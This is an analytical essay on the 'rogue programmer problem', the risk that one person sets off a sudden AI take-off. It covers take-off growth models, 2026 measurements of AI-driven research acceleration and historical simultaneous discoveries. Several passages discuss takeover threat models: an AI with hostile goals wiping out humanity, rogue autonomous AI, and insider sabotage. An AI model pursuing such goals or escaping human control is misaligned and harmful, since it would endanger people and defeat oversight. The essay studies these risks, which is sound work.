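# Whether one individual can produce a decisive AI advance: the rogue programmer problem and take-off speed

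## The claim and what it assumes

The rogue programmer problem is the risk that one person, against the agreed wishes of other developers, makes or releases the advance that sets off a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). Kristen Carlson named the problem in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), which is mostly a proposal for controlling advanced AI with blockchains and has four paragraphs on the rogue programmer. If Carlson is right about the problem, an agreement among nearly all AI developers would not be enough to prevent such a rise, because one person outside the agreement could still set it off. Otherwise, the actors that matter are the few organisations with the money and staff to build the most capable systems.

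### Terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers usually train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. In training, an automatic procedure runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) includes a definition from the Center for Humane Technology that describes AI systems as more "grown" than programmed. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model and need not repeat the training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "open-weight" to describe a model whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

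Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. It is a stricter term than "general-purpose AI", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for any system that can do a wide variety of tasks. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved version then finds further improvements. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that such machines would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

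Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is sudden if it lasts days to months and gradual if it lasts years. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) uses the phrase "hard takeoff" for a case in which the first AGI rapidly triggers a succession of more powerful ones. An advance is decisive if it starts a take-off or gives whoever holds it a lead others cannot close.

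Governments and their advisers now take the possibility of such an acceleration seriously. Bengio and colleagues, whose report is backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting capability research before anyone builds an AGI that could automate that research, because such a system might set off gains nobody could control.

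### Two claims under one name

Carlson begins with an individual, "amoral, misguided, naïve, or malevolent", who "could make the single advance generating AGI". Carlson says the risk depends on how close the technology is to a single leap that causes take-off. This treats generating AGI and causing take-off as one event, though they need not be. A machine with human ability might improve itself slowly, or hit some obstacle and stop. Treating them as one is easier in Carlson's paper than elsewhere because Carlson uses "AGI" for an intelligence that is already superhuman. Anyone who uses the term in its ordinary sense must add the premise that AI will pass human ability soon after reaching it.

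The danger from one person depends on the distance to take-off, meaning how much further progress AI needs before it improves itself faster than diminishing returns slow it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, gave a numerical illustration of why a single leap might be enough in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He observed that an AI in which each self-improvement triggers 1.0006 further ones differs in kind from an AI in which each triggers 0.9994. If every improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more of the same size, the chain dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements. At 1.0006, the total has no limit. The two ratios differ by only 0.0012, and a clever person could conceivably close that gap with one good idea. In a field whose ratio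 is 0.5, the same increase would raise the total only from 2 improvements to about 2.005.

However, crossing the threshold does not by itself make a take-off sudden. At a ratio of 1.0006, each round of improvement is only 0.06 per cent larger than the one before, so the improvements take about 1,155 rounds to double in size. That is more than three years if a round takes a day, but less than a day if it takes a minute. Whether anyone has time to respond to a rogue programmer who tips the ratio past 1 therefore depends on how long each round takes. Carlson acknowledges that the speed is unknown but expects very little time, and raises the possibility that a malevolent AGI could arise within a fraction of a second of gaining the ability to program itself.

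After saying that one person could make the advance, Carlson turns to historical examples that give the claim little support. The examples are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz reached separately, and the atomic and hydrogen bombs, which the Soviet Union built within a few years of the United States. Carlson concludes that every innovation arrives in time, and that what looks like a great leap is the last step in a chain of work by many people, describing such feats as "large-scale group efforts". This suggests that an inventor contributes a lead time, the interval between one person's discovery and the moment someone else would have made it, rather than changing the world's course alone. On a more charitable reading, the last step may be small enough for one person to take because so many others have laid the ground for it. Carlson does not make this argument, but the passage needs it to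 support the claim about one person.

Carlson then changes the definition, writing that the problem arises when somebody gets around the terms of use agreed on by the people who contributed to a technology. A person can do this without inventing anything, and both of Carlson's examples are of this kind. One is a scientist who applied other people's gene-editing techniques to human eggs. The other is the builder of Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship, who had predicted that it would reach human-level intelligence within five to ten years. Carlson worries that the builder would combine other people's innovations to claim the first human-level AI, but does not assume that the builder could invent whatever is missing.

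The invention claim is that one person could discover the decisive advance, and the circumvention claim is that one person could assemble or release other people's work against their agreed terms. The two claims depend on different evidence. Proof that AI advances come only from large teams would refute the invention claim but not the circumvention claim, since one person could still obtain a team's work. Limits on publication would hinder someone who relies on published methods much more than someone who has just thought of a new one.

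Carlson's appendix, which sets out the argument as a proof, supports only the circumvention claim. Carlson assumes that malevolent or incompetent people exist and that they can freely obtain AGI technology, for instance as an application to which the user need only add goals, and concludes that malevolent use is certain. Because the proof starts from an AGI that somebody has already built, it has no bearing on whether an individual could invent one. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a malevolent person who can misuse AGI won't necessarily do so. The likelihood of misuse depends on how many such people there are and how strongly they are restrained. Carlson's corollary, that wider availability raises the probability of destructive use, is more modest and easier to accept.

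Carlson closes the passage with two difficulties: restrictions are unenforceable while researchers exchange ideas freely and patents are public, and there is no reliable way to tell how far off AGI is, "in time or succession of innovations". Carlson's remedy, a system of licences on a shared digital ledger, addresses the first. The second deserves more attention than Carlson gives it, because time and number of innovations are not interchangeable. Most forecasts of AGI give a date (Carlson cites a count of more than 1,300 published predictions by 2015), but the rogue programmer problem depends on the number of steps left. AGI could be twenty years away and need one idea that nobody has had, or two years away and need ten thousand engineering improvements that no individual could make. The journal version of the paper, published in July 2019, repeats the passage almost unchanged and does not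 develop the point further.

### The single defector

Yudkowsky had described the strategic core of the problem eleven years earlier, though without the rogue programmer. The 2008 chapter sorts proposals for reducing AI risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some require everyone, and others require a majority of a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy requires only a group with enough will, talent and money to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics. Majority strategies sometimes succeed if they have decades to work. Yudkowsky called strategies that need unanimity "unworkable" and noted that people still propose them.

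A strategy that requires unanimous compliance fails if even one person defects. When most drivers obey the speed limit, the roads are safer even though some drivers speed, because each offender does limited damage. But if one AI can do catastrophic damage by itself, a ban on building dangerous AI gives no protection when 999 developers comply and one does not. In Yudkowsky's view, whether a single defector could do that much harm depends on what kinds of AI are possible, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light.

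According to the chapter, this bleak case requires an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity even against the efforts of well-designed AIs, and no AI able to stop people from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compares it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually comes up. But he thought this balance of abilities unlikely, and put more weight on what the chapter calls a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends on the first AI to cross a key threshold, and so on the group that builds it. An AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks, while rival projects are few and far behind, could wipe out humanity if its goals are hostile and could block hostile successors if they are not.

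A lone defector poses a different threat in these two worlds. Where nobody can stop the dealing, it hardly matters when the defector acts. Under a first-mover effect, the defector has to win a race, and one who arrives a month after a well-run laboratory is too late. Carlson's paper does not distinguish the two cases, but the invention claim depends on the second, because an inventor whose only advantage is lead time can prevail only if being early is decisive.

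Yudkowsky presented the case for the first-mover effect as a judgement: sharp jumps in intelligence are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", though Yudkowsky could offer no precise calculation. The scenario in which self-improvement takes weeks assumes that AI projects are sparse, which is less plausible now. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025 alone. With that many developers, a lead of weeks is hard to hold unless take-off is very fast. Yudkowsky also argued that growth in available computing power lowers the minimum sophistication needed to build an AI but does nothing to make the result safe. That argument has held up better, and it implies that the number of potential defectors rises over time even if nobody's intentions change.

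### Who the one person is

Three kinds of people could fit Carlson's description. The outside inventor has no special access, and needs both a new idea that well-funded laboratories have missed and enough compute to use it. The assembler invents little, and combines published methods, public code and open-weight models in a way their makers would not permit. It is unclear whether these public parts can add up to a decisive advance when the organisations with the most resources can read the same papers. The insider has authorised access to a leading laboratory's models, code or computers, which the other two lack.

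Carlson covers the insider in a table of failure modes, under sabotage "by someone with access", but not in the rogue programmer passage. The safeguards Carlson lists against an impostor are all identity checks, which are missing from the list for a person with access, presumably because this person would pass them.

What could stop the act also depends on the person's motive. Carlson's four adjectives reduce to three motives. An amoral person wants money, credit or the satisfaction of solving the problem, and does not care about the limit that others have agreed on. A malicious person wants to cause harm. A mistaken person, Carlson's "misguided" or "naïve" one, believes the act is safe or even beneficial. Penalties may deter amoral people, who have something to lose, but will do less to deter malicious ones. Mistaken people may not see that a rule applies to them, but evidence could change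 their minds.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by Yoshua Bengio, gives the clearest account of the malicious case. Bengio argues that once a recipe for a dangerous autonomous AI is generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people are enough. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise, and its effects are disastrous but local. Because Bengio's argument assumes the recipe is already available, it too belongs with circumvention, and it grows stronger as code and hardware become easier to get. Bengio also describes people who unwittingly build such a system because they cannot make its goals match their own, but the examples are armies and companies under competitive pressure, and an individual who made the same error would have far fewer resources. Neither of Carlson's two cases involves malice. Carlson attributes the gene editing to ambition and money, and describes the robot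 builder's motives as noble and possibly naïve.

### What has to be true

For one person to set off a sudden take-off, several things must hold at once, and the chance of all of them is the product of each one's probability given those before it. Seven conditions at one half apiece would come to less than 1 per cent if they were independent. They are not. A shorter distance to take-off makes the remaining step smaller and so easier for one person, and better AI assistants both shorten the distance and stand in for a research team. Multiplying separate guesses would therefore understate the risk, perhaps badly. The conditions are these:

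1. AI is close enough to a sudden take-off that one further step would start it.
2. One person can supply that step, by discovery, assembly or release, before someone better placed does.
3. The step works with the compute that this person can obtain, either because it improves existing kinds of model cheaply or because it opens the way to a new kind of AI that needs much less.
4. The person can do the work of a team, with the help of AI research agents, or can take the results of a team's work from inside a laboratory.
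5. Among all the people in that position, at least one is willing to act.
6. Consensus norms, the limits that developers have agreed on and that have no legal force, do not hold that person back.
7. No measure that works without the person's consent prevents the act or contains its effects in time.

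## How to measure the distance to a sudden take-off

A single advance can start a sudden take-off only if AI is already close to one, and Carlson saw no reliable way to tell how close it is. Economists and AI researchers have since built models of self-improving AI. These models can be used to distinguish discoveries that would bring take-off forward by a few months from those that would change whether it happens at all, although they do not give a date for it.

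### The feedback loop

I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one than people can. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, in which the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Each AI can be better than the last without the process running away, because the gains may shrink from round to round and die out, as they do in Yudkowsky's chain when the ratio is below 1.

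The loop can run through hardware or software. New chips need factories that take years to build, but developers can use better software almost at once. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define software as everything except the hardware, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding, which is ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. They conclude that software improvements alone could plausibly sustain an accelerating loop once AI can do all the research and development (R&D) that people now do at AI companies.

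In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a researcher a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, and assume that an AI with expert ability would need no more compute to run than current models. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

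Eth and Davidson stress that their loop needs no sudden jump in capability, because ordinary improvements are enough once they feed back into research. This is hard to reconcile with Carlson's picture of a single advance. If thousands of small improvements together carry AI past a threshold, somebody will make the last one needed, but withholding it would delay take-off only until the next improvement arrived.

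### The growth equation

Most recent models start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on A. When p is 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When p is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage rises with A, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, where A becomes infinite at a finite time. If A starts at 1, that time is 1/((p − 1)k). Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The equation would stop fitting before then, though perhaps only after an enormous rise.

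Yudkowsky's chain of self-improvements with a ratio of 1.0006 grows exponentially, since each round exceeds the last by a fixed percentage. An asymptote requires the percentage itself to keep growing.

Small differences in p barely affect A at first but change it greatly later. With k = 1 per year and A = 1 at the start, A after one year is 2.59 if p = 0.9, 2.72 if p = 1, and 2.87 if p = 1.1. After five years the values are 58, 148 and 1,024. At ten years the curve with p = 1.1 reaches its vertical asymptote, while the curve with p = 0.9 has only reached 1,024. A year of noisy measurements would probably not be enough to tell these cases apart.

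The exponent comes from the economics of ideas. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ covers duplication and poor coordination: at λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth is slower than exponential.

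Ord then follows Davidson and other economists in replacing human researchers with AI. If A measures how efficiently AI uses compute, the amount of AI labour is the available compute C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Ord notes that the equation describes a workforce that grows but doesn't become more intelligent, so it is something of a lower bound on what might happen.

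Chan and colleagues use a different quantity, the returns to research effort, r, which their supplement defines as λ/β. It has the same threshold as p, because λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ − β exceeds 0. The two are easy to confuse because of this and because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent. They are related by p − 1 = β(r − 1). If r is 1.5 and β is 1, then p is 1.5, and with k = 1 and A = 1 the asymptote is two years away. With the same r but a β of 0.2, p is only 1.1 and the asymptote is ten years away. r is therefore enough to determine whether progress would accelerate under full automation, but determining how sharply also requires β.

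### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

Ord makes two corrections to this picture. The first is that growth faster than exponential doesn't always end in an asymptote. It does if the rate of improvement is A^p, but not in Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A. There, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential and stays finite at every date. Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. To test any formula, one adds up the time needed for each small gain in A, all the way to infinity. There is an asymptote only if the total is finite.

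The more important correction is to the assumption, in the equations above, that improvement is continuous. A developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next, and Ord calls the length of this round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so finite improvements can't add up to infinity by then. Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but A remains finite at every date, whereas under the continuous equation dA/dt = A² it reaches infinity in a finite time.

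Growth reaches an asymptote only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks quickly towards zero. Ord uses a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks real improvement times will stop shrinking well before that point. Some improvement loops take decades (replacing the machines that print chips), some take months (improving a model's main training run), and a few take seconds (rewriting scaffolding), but the quick ones affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects growth to speed up while machines replace human working time, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling.

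If each new generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce, that limits how sudden a take-off can be. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. A take-off that needed such a run in every round could not be over in days, whoever started it. One that worked by repeatedly modifying an already trained model might be over that quickly, but nobody knows whether that route can go far enough. Ord does not find the minimum reassuring, because AI that only made research ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into each year, even with the shape of the curve unchanged.

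### What one discovery is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 1.2, k = 1 per year and A = 1 at the start. The asymptote is then five years away, and capability after t years is (5/(5 − t))^5. If one person now makes a discovery that doubles A overnight, it skips the 0.65 years the field would have taken to reach A = 2 by itself, leaving 4.35 years before the asymptote. Growth then continues along the same curve as before.

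A discovery that doubled k or raised p from 1.2 to 1.4 would halve the wait to 2.5 years. If p had been 0.9, there would have been no asymptote, but raising p to 1.1 would create one ten years away. A single discovery alters the course of growth only if it changes k or p; otherwise it moves AI further along the path the field was already on. Since k = δC^λ, k rises when researchers become more productive overall or get more compute. Changing p requires something more unusual, such as a way for millions of AI researchers to work in parallel without duplication, or a new kind of AI in which good ideas are plentiful again. A jump in A may also change k or p if it lets AI take over research tasks that only people could do before.

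The size of a lead depends heavily on when someone holds it. For the same example, the table shows how much time the field would save if A doubled, and how many times more capable an AI is if its developer is three months ahead of the field.

| Time left for the field | A | Time saved by doubling A | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 236 days | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 98 | 95 days | 1.9 times |
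| 1 year | 3,125 | 47 days | 4.2 times |
| 6 months | 100,000 | 24 days | 32 times |

A three-month lead is hardly decisive five years before take-off but may be decisive six months before it, even though a discovery of a given size saves less time as take-off approaches. An early discovery could also grow into an overwhelming advantage if its finder kept it secret and nobody else made it, but in the five-year example they would have to keep the secret for more than four years.

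Two of the example's assumptions favor the lone inventor. First, the example gives the leader the same k as everyone else, even though k includes compute. If λ is 1, a person with a thousandth of the field's compute has a thousandth of its k, and at A = 1 would be 5,000 years from the asymptote instead of five. Second, the example ignores generation time. If improvements arrive in three-month rounds, a one-round lead makes the leader 1.25 times as capable as the follower at the start. At the level of capability where the continuous curve has six months left, the ratio is 3.5 rather than 32. A lead still gains value near take-off, but much less than the example suggests.

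### Estimates of r and the frictions

Researchers can estimate r from periods of steady progress, when growth in the research workforce offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's equation, r is then the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of the workforce. If software efficiency doubled every year while the workforce took 18 months to double, r would be 1.5. If AI then took over the research, the workforce would grow as fast as A, which is faster than steady progress requires, so progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science, and found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown.

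Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill, who obtained central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p and r are both about 1.39, but they match only because β is close to 1. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is how long training efficiency has recently taken to double through software alone. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The equation puts infinitely many further doublings in the next two months, so it must fail within that time.

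The 4.5-month figure can also be used to estimate roughly how big a lead a single discovery would give. At the recent pace, someone who doubled training efficiency would be 4.5 months ahead of the field, and someone who raised it tenfold would be about 15 months ahead.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1, and a value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6. A likely cause is the rapid growth of compute over the same years. Chan and colleagues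 acknowledge that some gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only because compute grew, and that r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β unchanged would put r at 0.99, just under the threshold, though λ and β are estimated from the same data and would probably change together.

Other errors bias estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a great many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. On balance, r is more likely above 1 than below it, but the margin is too small to rely on heavily. Because r applies only after AI has taken over research entirely, it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

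Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss, and the supply of compute and data is another. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. This constraint is weaker if small experiments predict large-scale results well enough. After 2028, the stock of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress, although AI can generate its own training data in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

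Tasks that resist automation could also slow overall progress. Davidson and other economists found conditions under which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist or how much they matter. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence either way on the last friction, which is processes that take a fixed time, such as training runs.

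The frictions matter for the rogue programmer problem because a single discovery could have the most effect by removing the one that is holding progress back. If the need for huge experiments prevents take-off, a reliable way to predict large-scale results from small ones would help far more than another gain in efficiency. But outsiders do not know which friction is limiting progress, so a lone inventor would have to guess.

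### Research automation at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies published unusually detailed figures in 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, and the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Tom's Hardware described a recurring test in which each new Anthropic model tries to make training code run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

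These figures show how far automation has spread, but they are a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI did 80 per cent of a fixed set of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole set would be finished only five times as fast. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises with eight times as much code. Assuming that the new code is as good as the old, output more than doubled in every model Kwa considered, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, disagree. Personal impressions are weaker evidence still. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with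 AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

OpenAI's figures give more detail about what AI still does badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The rate varied by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks checking training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.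 These success rates are also an incomplete measure of automation, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the hardest for themselves.

The pace of improvement in the models themselves is closer to what the growth equation describes. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the speed had doubled, and that its tests were becoming too easy to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence so far on the distance to take-off. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central result that, since October 2025, scores on an index of benchmark tests have risen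 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

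A doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that overall progress combines better software with more computing power, so doubling it through software alone means finding software improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the software speed-up. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

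If growth follows the equation with p above 1, which is a strong assumption, an acceleration in growth implies how much time is left before the asymptote. The percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to that time, so if the rate doubled over one year, half the remaining time passed in that year and one more year is left. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. An acceleration of 1.3 times would leave more than three years, and 3 times would leave six months. The central figure, a doubling, agrees with what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation, superintelligence within a year.

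This assumes that p is above 1 and stays there. Ord's account also predicts a doubling, as machine time replaces human time, but then a steady, much faster pace. No measurement of the acceleration so far can distinguish the two, because, as Ord shows, whether growth explodes depends on the whole future course of the curve. The choice of scale also matters. A linear rise in chess rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and a benchmark index has no more natural a unit than a chess rating. A better sign of approaching take-off would be a fall in generation time, which Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report.

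The public also has weaker evidence than METR had. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as a single step up with no change in the underlying pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, before its August report. A programmer outside the leading companies would know even less about how near take-off was, and so about how much a lead was worth.

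OpenAI's data give some reason for caution. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) noticed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the November charts showed a steep rise in the use of agents and the amount of code, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This would be expected if compute for experiments were becoming the limit, though researchers might equally be running fewer, better experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in late November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

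### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed about how far away that is. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove, which one participant called a "quantum leap".

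A rogue programmer is more likely to find a decisive idea alone if the academics are right, whereas on the companies' view the remaining work suits organisations with large staffs and a lot of compute. The interviews don't show which view is right. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

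Their age lets us check some of the milestones that participants proposed. One participant would look for AI that gave researchers a tenfold boost, about what Cotra inferred for Anthropic fourteen months later. Several pointed to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured in human working time. Chan and colleagues note that this has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that if the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take people months. Ord warns against using the time horizon to measure distance, because even an infinite one would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still lack the creativity to do original research.

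Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought telling good ideas from bad was harder than producing them. OpenAI's figures from September 2026 so far fit the expectation that having ideas is harder to automate. Agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

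## How much of an AI advance comes from one person

The invention claim requires one person to make a large advance well before anyone else would have. Whether a past discovery was of this kind depends on how large the gain was, how many people it took, and how far ahead of others they were. A lone programmer cannot make a gain that takes hundreds of people, and a gain that several rivals were about to make anyway changes little.

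Lead time is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. When two people make the same discovery independently, the time between their discoveries measures it directly, but most people stop looking for a discovery once somebody publishes it. Without such a gap, the best evidence is how close rivals already were, whether a different method gives the same gain, and how long the field would need to improve as much by other means. For AI, Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency gives a rough way to estimate the last of these.

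### Discoveries before AI

Isaac Newton worked out calculus in 1665 and 1666, roughly nine years before Gottfried Leibniz reached it independently. This was a huge advance by one person, but the lead gave Newton no power over anybody. He published no full account until 1704, twenty years after Leibniz's first paper. Calculus did not improve itself, and other people had to apply it before it changed much outside mathematics.

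The bombs Carlson mentions alongside calculus are quite different. The United States tested a fission bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The four-year gap understates the American lead, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design to Moscow.

The fusion bomb comes closer to a single leap. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller came up with its central idea, which was to use radiation from a fission explosion to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet physicists reached the same idea about three years later. The United States ran its full-scale test in November 1952, and the Soviet Union ran its own in November 1955. (A Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 used some fusion, but its design could not be made much more powerful.) Two people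 supplied the American idea, but producing an explosion took another twenty months, even with a state's laboratories and factories.

Sociologists have collected many more cases of simultaneous discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the parts for it, whoever is alive at the time. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton described 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in 34.

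Merton's figures on timing are weaker evidence that discoveries are inevitable than people often assume. About 20 per cent of the repeated discoveries fell within a year of each other and another 18 per cent within two years, but in 34 per cent the gap was ten years or more. Long lead times therefore do happen, although news travelled slowly for much of the period Merton covered, and someone today would probably read about a discovery before repeating it.

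A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how common they are, since it leaves out everything that only one person found. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a way to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined as many blindfolded pickers as there are apples on a tree, each reaching for one at random. By chance, 37 per cent of the apples get no picker, 37 per cent get one and 26 per cent get two or more. The model predicts three times as many double discoveries as triple ones, and Merton found 3.5 times as many. If the model is roughly right, 58 per cent of the discoveries that anyone makes have only one discoverer.

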